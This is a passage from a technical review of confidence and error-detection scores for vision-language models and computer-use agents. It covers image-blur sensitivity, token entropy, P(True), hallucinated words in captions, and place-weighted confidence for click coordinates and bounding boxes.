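Zhang tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on POPE (whether an object is present), MMVP (simple visual details) and HallusionBench (charts and visual illusions). The VSI was below 0.05 on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. That cutoff is fairly loose, since a fall from 0.80 to 0.66 still counts as insensitive. When Zhang blurred the whole image for 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% fell below the cutoff, compared with about 42% when only the region was blurred. So the model did use the image, but often not the part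 the method picked out.

Some of this insensitivity is probably correct behaviour. POPE normally asks about as many absent objects as present ones, but the search program found a region for more than 97% of the questions. For many absent objects, it must have selected a region showing something else, and blurring that region shouldn't change a correct "no".

Zhang argues that the vision encoder detects the blur but the language model doesn't use that information. On 83 images with a low VSI for Qwen3-VL, a small classifier reading each model's vision encoder could tell blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time (chance is 50%). The models' most probable token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. This shows that some information about the blur doesn't reach the output. It doesn't show that the model had the right answer available and failed to use it, because an encoder can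 detect that an area is blurry without capturing what the model needs to answer the question.

### Whether image reliance finds errors that confidence misses

Zhang also compared image reliance with the maximum token probability, which ranks one-token greedy answers exactly as sequence log-probability does. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the six models:

| Questions | Maximum probability | VSI, region blurred | VSI, whole image blurred |
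|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| MMVP | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| HallusionBench | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Maximum probability had the highest average on all three sets, though on two of them it was not much better than guessing. Its results varied widely between models. On POPE, its AUROC was 0.85 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but 0.54 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It fell slightly below chance for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP (0.484) and HallusionBench (0.488), and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMVP (0.496).

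On average, blurring the region detected wrong answers no better than chance. Among Qwen3-VL's answers on MMVP, the fifth that relied least on the region had an error rate of 15%, compared with 25% for the fifth that relied most. On POPE the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 10.5% for the fifth that relied least and 0% for the fifth that relied most. Withholding every answer that relied little on the region would therefore help on questions like those in POPE but do harm on questions like those in MMVP.

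Image reliance may still be worth combining with other scores. Zhang put the scores on a common scale, added them in various combinations, and compared the signals in each of the 18 pairings of model and question set. Maximum probability was best in ten pairings, a combination that included VSI in seven, and whole-image VSI alone in one. The largest gain Zhang highlights was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMVP, where adding the two blur scores gave 0.68, against 0.50 for maximum probability. But choosing the best of several combinations on the test data makes the combinations look better than they would be in use. The sum of the two blur scores had a lower average than maximum probability on every question set, so a developer would need labelled answers to know where to use it.

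The highest AUROC values for image reliance came from multiple-choice questions on MMStar, where Zhang blurred the whole image. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the AUROC was 0.85 on only 34 maths questions and 0.87 on only 46 science questions. These were the highest of 36 results. With LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC on the maths questions was 0.29, so answers that depended more on the image were more often wrong. Zhang doesn't compare VSI with maximum probability on MMStar.

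Many answers are also missing from the main comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a meaningless repeated token on 333 of the 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these outputs because they reflect a decoding fault rather than a failure to use the image. That is reasonable for studying image reliance, but the AUROC values for these two models therefore cover only the questions they answered.

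A small group of errors would escape any confidence threshold. On 11 questions across the three sets, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 were all confidently wrong with low image reliance. In the six examples Zhang shows, every model gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.99, and blurring the relevant region barely changed that probability.

### Short and long answers from twelve models

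*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of confidence scores for vision-language models. It covers twelve InternVL and Qwen-VL models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models gave short answers to multiple-choice exam questions from ScienceQA and MMMU, and to open questions from MM-Vet that need a word or a number. They answered FSVQA questions in full sentences. They gave long answers to LLaVA-Bench questions and to the MM-Vet questions with an added instruction to answer in detail. GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

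The token-based score with the best results was the maximum entropy, the entropy at the answer's most uncertain position. They compared it with P(True), semantic entropy and kernel language entropy. Kernel language entropy also samples ten answers, but instead of sorting them into groups it records how many of each pair imply each other and computes an entropy from the resulting network. It therefore still gives useful scores when nearly every sample would form its own group. These are the average AUROC values:

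| Score | Passes through the model | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

On short answers, entropy at a temperature of 1 nearly matched the best method with less than a fifth of the passes. The difference in total computation is larger, because the two sampling methods also make up to 90 calls to a second model to compare the ten answers. The entropy result fits Welch and colleagues' finding that the probability of one direct answer about an image can be a better signal of error than agreement among ten answers, as long as the model doesn't write out its reasoning first.

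The low values at a temperature of 0.1 come from the settings the models used to write their answers. If one token has a probability of 0.60 and the only alternative has 0.40, that temperature raises the first to 0.98. The software also keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total of 90%, so it drops the alternative and records a probability of 1 and an entropy of zero. With two candidates, this happens whenever the original split is more uneven than about 55 to 45. A developer who records probabilities after these adjustments will lose most of the signal, whatever score they compute from them.

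Seifi and colleagues had each model answer the question a second time at a temperature of 1 and measured the entropy in that second answer, though the user would see only the first. They didn't test a simpler option, which is to compute the ordinary sequence log-probability from the first answer's token probabilities before applying the temperature and the cutoff. That wouldn't require a second answer.

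### What the likelihood results add

Seifi and colleagues also tested the negative log-probability of the written tokens, both as an average over the answer and at the least probable token. They did not test the sum. The table compares these scores with entropy, all from the second answer at a temperature of 1, with kernel language entropy as a reference:

| Questions | Mean negative log-probability | Largest negative log-probability | Maximum entropy | Kernel language entropy |
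|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MMMU | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet, short | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| FSVQA | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet, long | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Entropy matched or beat the largest negative log-probability on all six sets, usually beating it by 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected with randomly sampled answers, because their log-probability is only a noisy estimate of the entropy. The study doesn't show whether, for images, entropy would also beat the log-probability of a greedy answer.

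The two versions of MM-Vet are the best evidence on the effect of answer length, since they use the same 218 questions and images. Asking for detailed answers hardly changed accuracy, which was 55.4% for short answers and 54.6% for long ones. But the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.57 for maximum entropy and from 0.73 to 0.55 for the largest negative log-probability. The AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73, perhaps because a full answer gives the model more to judge.

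Changing the format had much less effect than changing the length. When the researchers removed the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but the AUROC of maximum entropy only moved from 0.76 to 0.79. (This test used only the four largest models.)

Taking the maximum didn't help much here, although it should protect a score from dilution. In a long description, the most uncertain token may only reflect a choice between two good ways to continue a sentence, and longer texts contain more of these choices. The grading also makes long answers difficult for any token score. Each answer gets one label, so a single wrong claim can get the whole answer marked wrong. GPT-4o also compared the text with a reference, not with the image.

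### How many questions the system could answer

Seifi and colleagues also measured the highest coverage each model could reach with a selective risk of 20% or less:

| Score | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, temperature 0.1 | 32% | 19% | 8% |
| Maximum entropy, temperature 1 | 49% | 47% | 9% |
| P(True) | 45% | 65% | 36% |
| Kernel language entropy | 51% | 56% | 33% |
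| Perfect ranking | 78% | 86% | 70% |

The last row is the model's accuracy divided by 0.8. This is the share of questions that a system with a perfect ranking would answer if it gave all its right answers first and then added wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the answers given.

With entropy, the models could give only 9% of their long answers within the limit, though more than half of their long answers were right. Coverage for short answers also differed widely between question sets, which the averages don't show. On ScienceQA, coverage was 95%, but the models were right on 85% of the questions, so most models could have answered everything without any score. On MMMU, where they were right on 46%, coverage was 15%. The largest negative log-probability gave almost the same coverage, with 94% on ScienceQA and 14% on MMMU.

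Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. An error rate of 20% is also too high for many uses, including most medical ones.

### Finding the wrong words in a description

A caption can be mostly right and still mention a dog that isn't there, so scoring each word may be more useful than scoring the whole text. *HalLoc* is a set of about 156,000 answers, instructions and captions in which individual words are labeled for errors. The labels mark objects that aren't in the picture, wrong properties, wrong relations between objects and wrong settings. On average, 2.7 of the 58 words in a caption are wrong, or about 5%, so the mean log-probability of the caption mostly reflects the correct words.

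Park and colleagues created most of the errors in their dataset by having GPT-4 insert wrong details into correct texts, rather than collecting errors from the models' own captions. Some of these details came from wrong answers that vision-language models had given to separate questions. This method gives precise labels at a large scale, and they used these labels to train a small detector that outputs a probability of error for each word. But the set is a poor test of log-probability. A phrase that another model inserted may be improbable for the model being tested, while that model's own mistakes are by definition words it assigned enough probability to generate. A log-probability score could therefore perform better on inserted errors than on real ones.

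Zhao and colleagues tested whether token scores could find words that name absent objects in captions the model had written itself. On 50 photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, entropy had an AUROC of 0.38 and maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.40. Both are below chance, so the model tended to be more confident about the wrong words than about the others. The difference between the log-probabilities with and without the image had an AUROC of 0.59.

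This result rests on very few errors, since only about 1.2% of the words were wrong, which would be around 60 words in 50 captions. The comparison also seems to include every word in the caption. A larger sample of 100 images had 9,397 labelled words, or about 94 per caption, and only object names could count as errors. Object names may be easier to predict than adjectives and turns of phrase, whether or not the objects are in the image. A fairer test would compare the names of absent objects with the names of present ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model is more confident in the names of invented objects than in correct words, though it does suggest that one can't find invented objects by looking for the least certain words in a caption.

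Image reliance was also only slightly better than chance at detecting wrong words. In the larger sample, its AUROC was 0.57, and it averaged 0.21 for correct words and 0.19 for wrong ones. Averaging it over a caption gave an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting captions with at least one invented object, so dilution affects image reliance as well as log-probability.

Zhao and colleagues also found that image reliance falls as a caption goes on. On 30 photographs, it averaged 0.39 for LLaVA-1.5 in the first half of the caption and 0.07 in the second. They interpret this as the model drifting away from the image and towards what usually comes next in text, but some decline would happen even in a perfect caption, because the words already written contain information from the image. Once a caption mentions a man on a surfboard, the model can predict "wave" without the image, and the word is probably still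 right.

### What the remedies gain and cost

Some methods change the image and check whether the sampled answers change. Seifi and colleagues tested two of them. VASE compares the meanings of answers to the original image with those of answers to a noisy copy. With five samples, its average AUROC was 0.71. Semantic entropy scored 0.68 with five samples and 0.71 with ten. VL-Uncertainty blurs the image by increasing amounts while rewording the question. With ten samples, it also scored 0.71, the same as semantic entropy with ten.

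The researchers' own method chooses the score by the length of the answer, using maximum entropy at a temperature of 1 for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. It then asks the question again, telling the model to reply "unknown" if it isn't confident, and treats the original answer as unreliable if the model does. With three passes in total, the method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy with eleven. The researchers chose the length limits to match the question sets they tested on, so the gain may be smaller on others. Coverage improved much less, from 46% to 48%, and on long answers it stayed at 36%.

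P(True) becomes a better choice as models grow. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters and 0.75 for those with 26 billion or more, while maximum entropy stayed at about 0.67. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) reached 0.76 and kernel language entropy 0.72. P(True) is therefore the better default for image descriptions from a large open model, and token scores should be kept for short answers.

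Zhao and colleagues use image reliance to prevent errors instead of detecting them. As the model writes, their method, SAFE, runs it with and without the image and lowers the scores of tokens that the image doesn't support. This takes about twice the computation of comparable methods. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions, the share of LLaVA-1.5 answers with invented content fell from 76% with ordinary beam search to 44% with SAFE. On COCO captions, the share mentioning at least one object that wasn't in the image fell only from 56% to 53%, and the captions were 7% shorter, so the rate per word barely changed. The large gain on MMHal-Bench depends on a single language-model judge, which may favour short and cautious answers.

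### Confidence in the question or in the answer

Some of these scores reflect the question more than the answer the user sees. For a one-token answer, the entropy depends on the image and the question but not on which token the model wrote. For longer answers, Seifi and colleagues measured entropy in a second text, and on short questions it still predicted errors in the first text. Image reliance also depends partly on the question. Zhang found that different models tended to have low image reliance on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order.

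A score of this kind can be enough to decide whether to answer a question at all, because hard questions produce more errors. It can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question, since both would get the same score. The answers' log-probabilities can differ, but with images the higher one may belong to whichever answer is more probable from the text of the question alone. Before using log-probability to choose, a developer should check how much of the difference remains when the image is replaced with a blank one.

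## When the answer is a box or a click position

Vision-language models also answer questions about where something is, a task called visual localisation. A user may ask for the dog on the left of a photograph, or a computer-use agent, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots, may need the position of the "Save" button. Most of these models give the position by writing numbers as text, and the digits are called coordinate tokens. These have log-probabilities like any other token, so software can score a click before the agent makes it. This would be useful for clicks that can't be undone, such as those that send a payment or delete a file. But a wrong digit can move a click by one position or by several hundred, and the sum of the log-probabilities doesn't account for that difference.

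### How a position becomes tokens

A model writes a click position as two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, and a box as four, for its left, top, right and bottom edges. Many models scale these numbers from 0 to 999 along each side of the image, whatever its size, while others use pixels.

*Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of writing a number on this grid. The model can write ordinary digits, so that a three-digit number takes three tokens, or it can use a vocabulary with 1,000 special tokens, one for each position. With separate digits, each token narrows down the position. In 478, the 4 limits it to 400–499, the 7 limits it to 470–479, and the 8 picks one position.

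Ordinary training doesn't teach the model how far apart two numbers are, because the penalty depends only on the probability the model gives the correct tokens. If the correct number is 400 and the model gives 4 a probability of 0.7 as the first digit, the penalty for that digit is the same whether the other 0.3 goes to 3 or to 9. Sequence log-probability uses the same token probabilities, so it doesn't measure distance either.

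The grading, by contrast, is geometric. A click is right if it lands anywhere inside the target. For a box, researchers divide the area that it shares with the reference box by the total area that the two boxes cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

A box usually counts as right if its intersection over union (IoU) with the target, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. The effect of an error in the tens digit depends on the size of the target. Suppose a box is the right size but ten positions too far to the right. If the target is 100 positions wide, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82, and the box counts as right. If the target is 20 positions wide, the IoU is 10/30, or 0.33, and the box counts as wrong.

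### Where probability and distance disagree

Suppose an agent makes two clicks. It is certain of the vertical position both times, and these are the probabilities of the digits in the horizontal one:

| Click | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Product | Place-weighted log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.26 | −1.09 |

For the right click, the model has found the button but spreads its probability over neighbouring positions, all of which would hit it. For the wrong click, it was unsure which part of the screen to choose. The product ranks the wrong click higher, and so does the sum of the log-probabilities. The last column weights each digit's log-probability by its place value:

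$$\frac{100 \log p_{\text{hundreds}} + 10 \log p_{\text{tens}} + \log p_{\text{units}}}{111}$$

This ranks the correct click first. But it assumes that uncertainty about the hundreds digit means the position is uncertain by 100 or more, which isn't true near a multiple of 100.

Suppose a button runs from 390 to 410 and the model splits its probability almost evenly between 399 and 400, both of which would hit the button. It writes 400, with probabilities of 0.52, 0.97 and 0.90 for the three digits. On another screen, it misses a small icon because it gets the tens digit wrong, with digit probabilities of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95. The plain products are 0.45 for the right click and 0.28 for the wrong one, which is the correct order. The place-weighted scores are −0.59 and −0.13, which rank the wrong click above the right one.

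The probabilities recorded while the model wrote 400 show that the first digit could have been a 3, but not whether the model would then have written 399, a harmless difference, or 312. Finding out requires running the model again from the 3 or sampling several clicks. If a model uses one token per position, the probabilities of 399 and 400 appear in the same distribution, so software can add up those near the chosen position.

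This failure may be rare enough for the weighting to help on average. If a model is unsure among ten neighbouring positions, they straddle a multiple of 100 in about 8% of their possible placements on the grid.

### Place-value weighting on real screens

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, tested place-value weighting on agents that click on screenshots. Their score, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), uses the entropy at each digit instead of the log-probability of the digit the model wrote:

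$$\text{PACE} = -\frac{\sum_k v_k H_k}{\sum_k v_k}$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy at digit *k*, and $v_k$ is that digit's place value (100, 10 or 1). The sums include the digits of both coordinates, and the hundreds digits get 90% of the weight. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more confidence. The score needs no training and no extra pass through the model.

Two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata resemble the first worked example. The correct click had an entropy of 0.19 at a hundreds digit and 2.29 at a units digit, while the wrong click had 2.06 and 0.27. Averaging the entropy equally over the digits rated the correct click as more uncertain, whereas PACE rated the wrong click as more uncertain. P(True) was 0.98 for both.

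The main test was ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 tasks in 23 professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. Each task gives the agent a screenshot and an instruction. These are the AUROC values for three agents:

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability, whole response | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Mean token probability, coordinate tokens | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
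| Mean entropy, coordinate tokens | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| PACE | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

For EvoCUA, most of the gain came from leaving out the words and formatting around the coordinates. For MAI-UI, that hardly helped, and the gain came from using entropy and place values. The weighting itself added between 0.01 and 0.03, and for EvoCUA that gain was too small to rule out chance. The comparison does not include the plain sum of the log-probabilities.

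The exact weights matter little. PACE and weights fitted to labelled clicks both gave an average AUROC of 0.851, and using only the hundreds digits gave 0.847. Putting only about 57% of the weight on the hundreds digits still came within 0.01 of the best result.

The average token probability over the whole response can also stay almost the same when a task gets much harder. The agent MAI-UI had an average of 0.94 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it was right 49% of the time. On ScreenSpot-v2, which uses everyday apps and websites, its average was 0.95 and it was right 95% of the time. A threshold chosen on the easier screens would therefore probably let through far more errors on the harder ones.

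The AUROC values don't seem to cover all of these clicks. When EvoCUA declined the half of its clicks with the lowest PACE scores, 81% of the rest were right, which is about 40% of all the clicks in the test. But Li and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that EvoCUA is right on only 35% of all tasks. The ranking test probably includes only responses in which both coordinates have exactly three separate digits. If so, the results show how well PACE ranks well-formed clicks, and software would need to catch malformed responses in some other way.

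Place-value weighting helps most with large errors. For clicks that missed by at least 150 pixels, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.95 with PACE and 0.81 to 0.90 with unweighted entropy. For clicks that missed by less than 50 pixels, unweighted entropy did better for two of the three agents, probably because a near miss often has the right hundreds digit. One of the two was EvoCUA, which had an AUROC of 0.83 with unweighted entropy and 0.79 with PACE. When EvoCUA's click and the centre of the target were in the same hundred-position cell of the grid, the entropy of the tens digits was a better signal (0.81) than the entropy of the hundreds digits (0.75).

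The method also depends on how the model writes numbers. On phone screens 924 pixels wide and 2,100 high, UI-TARS-1.5 writes four digits, and the size of the screen largely fixes the thousands digit. Giving that digit the most weight raised the AUROC by 0.02 over unweighted entropy, while leaving the digit out raised the AUROC by 0.06. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which writes pixel positions on screens of different sizes, place weighting lowered the AUROC slightly. Place weighting can't work for models that write several digits as one token. Li and colleagues recommend unweighted entropy over the coordinate tokens when the digits have no fixed geometric meaning.

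### Sampling several clicks

SafeGround, another method from 2026, samples several clicks and measures how far apart they land. It handles the choice between 399 and 400 correctly because those clicks land next to each other. Li and colleagues used the spread of ten clicks, sampled at a temperature of 1, to score the greedy click. This score had a lower AUROC than PACE for every agent, although it took about ten times as much computation. A version that also counted how often the clicks fell in different patches of the screen did no better overall.

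Li and colleagues don't explain why sampling did worse, but ten sampled clicks give only a rough estimate of the distribution. If the model gives another button a 10% chance, all ten samples will miss that button 35% of the time, while the digit probabilities reflect that uncertainty in a single pass.

Sampling may be more useful for judging how far off a wrong click is. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, compared 27 scores on 16 combinations of model and test set. They measured how well each score separated right clicks from wrong ones and how well it ranked the wrong clicks by distance from the target. Scores that compare several clicks ranked wrong clicks best in 11 of the 16 combinations but detected errors best in only two. An agent could use such a score to decide whether to look again nearby or search the whole screen.

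### Boxes around the wrong object

A model can also draw a tight box around the wrong object. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*. They tested six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,200 phrases from RefCOCOg, a set of photographs with phrases that each describe one object. The mean log-probability of the coordinate tokens separated right boxes from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.612 to 0.665.

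A box counted as being on the wrong object if its IoU with the reference box was below 0.1. Such boxes made up 28% to 48% of errors, depending on the model, and 73% of them covered another labelled object in the photograph instead of the one the phrase described.

If a person can review a fifth of the answers, picking them at random would catch 20% of the wrong-object boxes on average. Picking the answers with the lowest log-probability caught 31%, and a detector that uses the model's internal state caught 61%.

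Place-value weighting can fix only part of this problem. It helps when the model was unsure of the object but averaging over the other digits hid that doubt. Many large errors on ScreenSpot-Pro were of this kind and could be detected from the model's doubt about the hundreds digits. But if a model gives a probability of 0.97 to every digit of a box around the wrong person, any weighted average of the digits' log-probabilities is the same as the unweighted one, so the box still looks reliable. Measuring image reliance wouldn't reveal the error either, because the answer did depend on the image, but on the wrong object in it.

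The number of wrong-object boxes with confidence this high is hard to estimate. The 31% comes from an unweighted mean, and weighting the digits might raise it somewhat. Repeated errors give another indication. Cui and colleagues reran four Qwen models in seven ways, for example with the image shifted, compressed or noisy. Between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place all seven times, so rerunning the model would not have caught them.

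### A second reading of the position

The detector that caught 61% compares the box the model writes with a box predicted from its internal state just before it writes the first coordinate. Cui and colleagues trained a linear map to make this prediction, using about 2,000 phrases and the boxes that the model itself wrote for them. They didn't need to know which of those boxes were right. The signal, which they call the self-prediction residual, is

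$$u = 1 - \text{IoU}(\text{predicted box}, \text{written box})$$

Suppose the model writes a box that runs from 100 to 300 across the image. If the predicted box has the same top and bottom edges and runs from 150 to 350, the IoU is 150/250 = 0.6, so the residual is 0.4. If the predicted box runs from 500 to 700, the two boxes don't overlap, so the residual is 1.

For three of the models, the predicted box was right only 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box. The prediction can still reveal that the written box is on the wrong object, because two objects are often further apart than the prediction's typical error of 7% to 8% of the image's side. When the written box was on the wrong object, the predicted box was on average about a quarter of the way from there to the right object. This suggests that the internal state contained some information about the right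 object that didn't reach the written answer.

The full detector puts the residual and a second score on a common scale, then adds half of the residual to the second score. The second score comes from a probe trained to predict how much the box would move if the model saw a shifted image or sampled its answer. Only training the probe requires running the model these extra times. In use, the detector added at most 13% to the model's answer time.

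Adding the residual to the coordinate tokens' mean log-probability raised the AUROC for detecting wrong-object boxes by 0.117 on average, so the two signals contain different information.

Adding the residual to the probe changes which errors the detector finds but barely changes how many. When a fifth of the answers were reviewed, the probe alone caught 51% of the wrong-object boxes and 52% of all errors. With the residual added, the detector caught 61% of the wrong-object boxes but still 52% of all errors. Across the six models, it caught 42 more wrong-object boxes than the probe alone and 41 fewer errors of other kinds, such as boxes that cut off part of the right object. The change helps a robot that only needs to grasp the right object, but not someone who needs exact outlines.

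The residual also works badly on small targets, because the predicted box is too imprecise. On Objects365, a photo dataset with many small objects, 60% to 67% of the written boxes were narrower than twice the prediction's typical error. For targets that narrow, adding the residual lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.03. Cui and colleagues suggest not using the residual if more than half of a model's boxes are that narrow, though they chose this limit after seeing the results.

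Much of the signal reflects how hard the phrase and photograph are. The average residual from the other five models on the same item predicted a model's errors about as well as its own residual did. But the residual also contains some information about the particular answer. When one model was right and another chose the wrong object, the wrong model had the higher residual 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

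Some of the boxes counted as wrong may have been right. Among the items that another project had re-checked, about a third of the wrong-object errors were on items with faulty labels. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, so customers of commercial models can't use it.

### Which scores carry over to another model or set of screens

The study by Kumar and colleagues, a benchmark called ARGUS, tests whether a score that works for one agent will work for another. It covers four open models and four sets of screenshots. ScreenSpot-V2 has everyday screens, ScreenSpot-Pro has professional programs, and OSWorld-G and UI-Vision have desktop tasks. These are the AUROC values for the sum of the token log-probabilities:

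| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The summed log-probability averaged 0.75, and perplexity, which ranks clicks by the mean log-probability, averaged 0.72. Most of that difference came from the 72-billion-parameter model, where the sum averaged 0.75 and perplexity 0.68. Mean token entropy was sometimes better than both, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on UI-Vision it scored 0.82, the best of all 27 methods.

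Every model had a lower AUROC on ScreenSpot-V2 than on ScreenSpot-Pro, although ScreenSpot-V2 is easier and the models were right on 88% to 96% of its screens. PACE also had a lower AUROC on ScreenSpot-V2 in tests by Li and colleagues, with a low of 0.60 for MAI-UI. This may be because the few errors left on easy screens are mostly confident ones, which token probabilities can't detect.

Methods that use the model's internal state were the most reliable. One of them, a small neural network called SAPLMA, averaged 0.83, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89. It needs labeled data, and here it was trained on a fifth of each test set. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, SAPLMA scored 0.88 and the log-probability sum scored 0.87, so the labels would have helped very little there.

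Kumar and colleagues ranked all 27 methods by AUROC for each combination of model and screens, then compared the rankings to measure how well a choice of method carries over. The rank correlation averaged 0.79 for the same model on different screens and 0.69 for different models on the same screens. An engineer can therefore reuse a method on new screens with some confidence, but should test it again after changing the model.

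Changing the model also affects some methods more than others. From the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, average AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by 0.10 for methods based on token probabilities, by 0.01 for methods based on internal states, and by 0.28 for sampling methods. The sampling average fell to almost exactly 0.5, and every sampling method scored close to chance, so something may have gone wrong in that run. The larger model also used compressed weights, so its size may not be the only cause of the other drops.

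Kumar and colleagues also tried to turn the scores into regions on the screen. For each click, they drew a circle large enough to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a fixed circle for the open models needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels, far larger than most buttons. Letting the radius vary with a confidence score reduced it from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels for UI-TARS. A score can therefore rank clicks well and still be of little help in locating the target.

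### When the service returns only text

Commercial services often withhold the log-probabilities, which rules out the sequence score, PACE and every other method based on token probabilities. Kumar and colleagues treated them as unavailable for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has never provided them. (For GPT-5.4 this may depend on the settings, since one user of OpenAI's forum did obtain them with reasoning switched off.)

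The remaining eight of the 27 methods compare sampled clicks, ask the model for its confidence, or check whether the click moves when the instruction or the image changes slightly. The share of sampled clicks within 50 pixels of the original click was best in six of the twelve combinations of model and test set, and verbalised confidence was best in the other six. The best method's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4, from 0.62 to 0.73 for Claude and from 0.79 to 0.97 for Gemini.

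Gemini's 0.97, from verbalised confidence on ScreenSpot-V2, deserves some suspicion. Gemini was right on only 45% of these easy screens, compared with 88% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of 273 clicks, 148 had the highest possible uncertainty, and only 2% of those were right. Kumar and colleagues consider this a genuine signal, but they also report that Gemini omitted its confidence in about half of its replies and that about a tenth of its clicks mixed two coordinate scales. If the software recorded a missing confidence as complete uncertainty, the score may have detected malformed replies more than doubt about the position.

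Results from open models did not predict which of the eight methods would work on commercial models. The correlation between the method rankings for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and those for the commercial models averaged 0.08, with individual values from −0.76 to 0.88. Among the open models, rankings of the same eight methods had an average correlation of 0.62, so the small number of methods doesn't explain the low correlation with the commercial models.

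The way an agent uses the model could also change the ranking. In this test, GPT-5.4 had to answer in one step and was right on 37% of the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks. With tools that let it crop and enlarge the screenshot, it reaches 85%. The remaining errors may be quite different, so a developer should choose a score by grading clicks from the agent in the setup it will run in.
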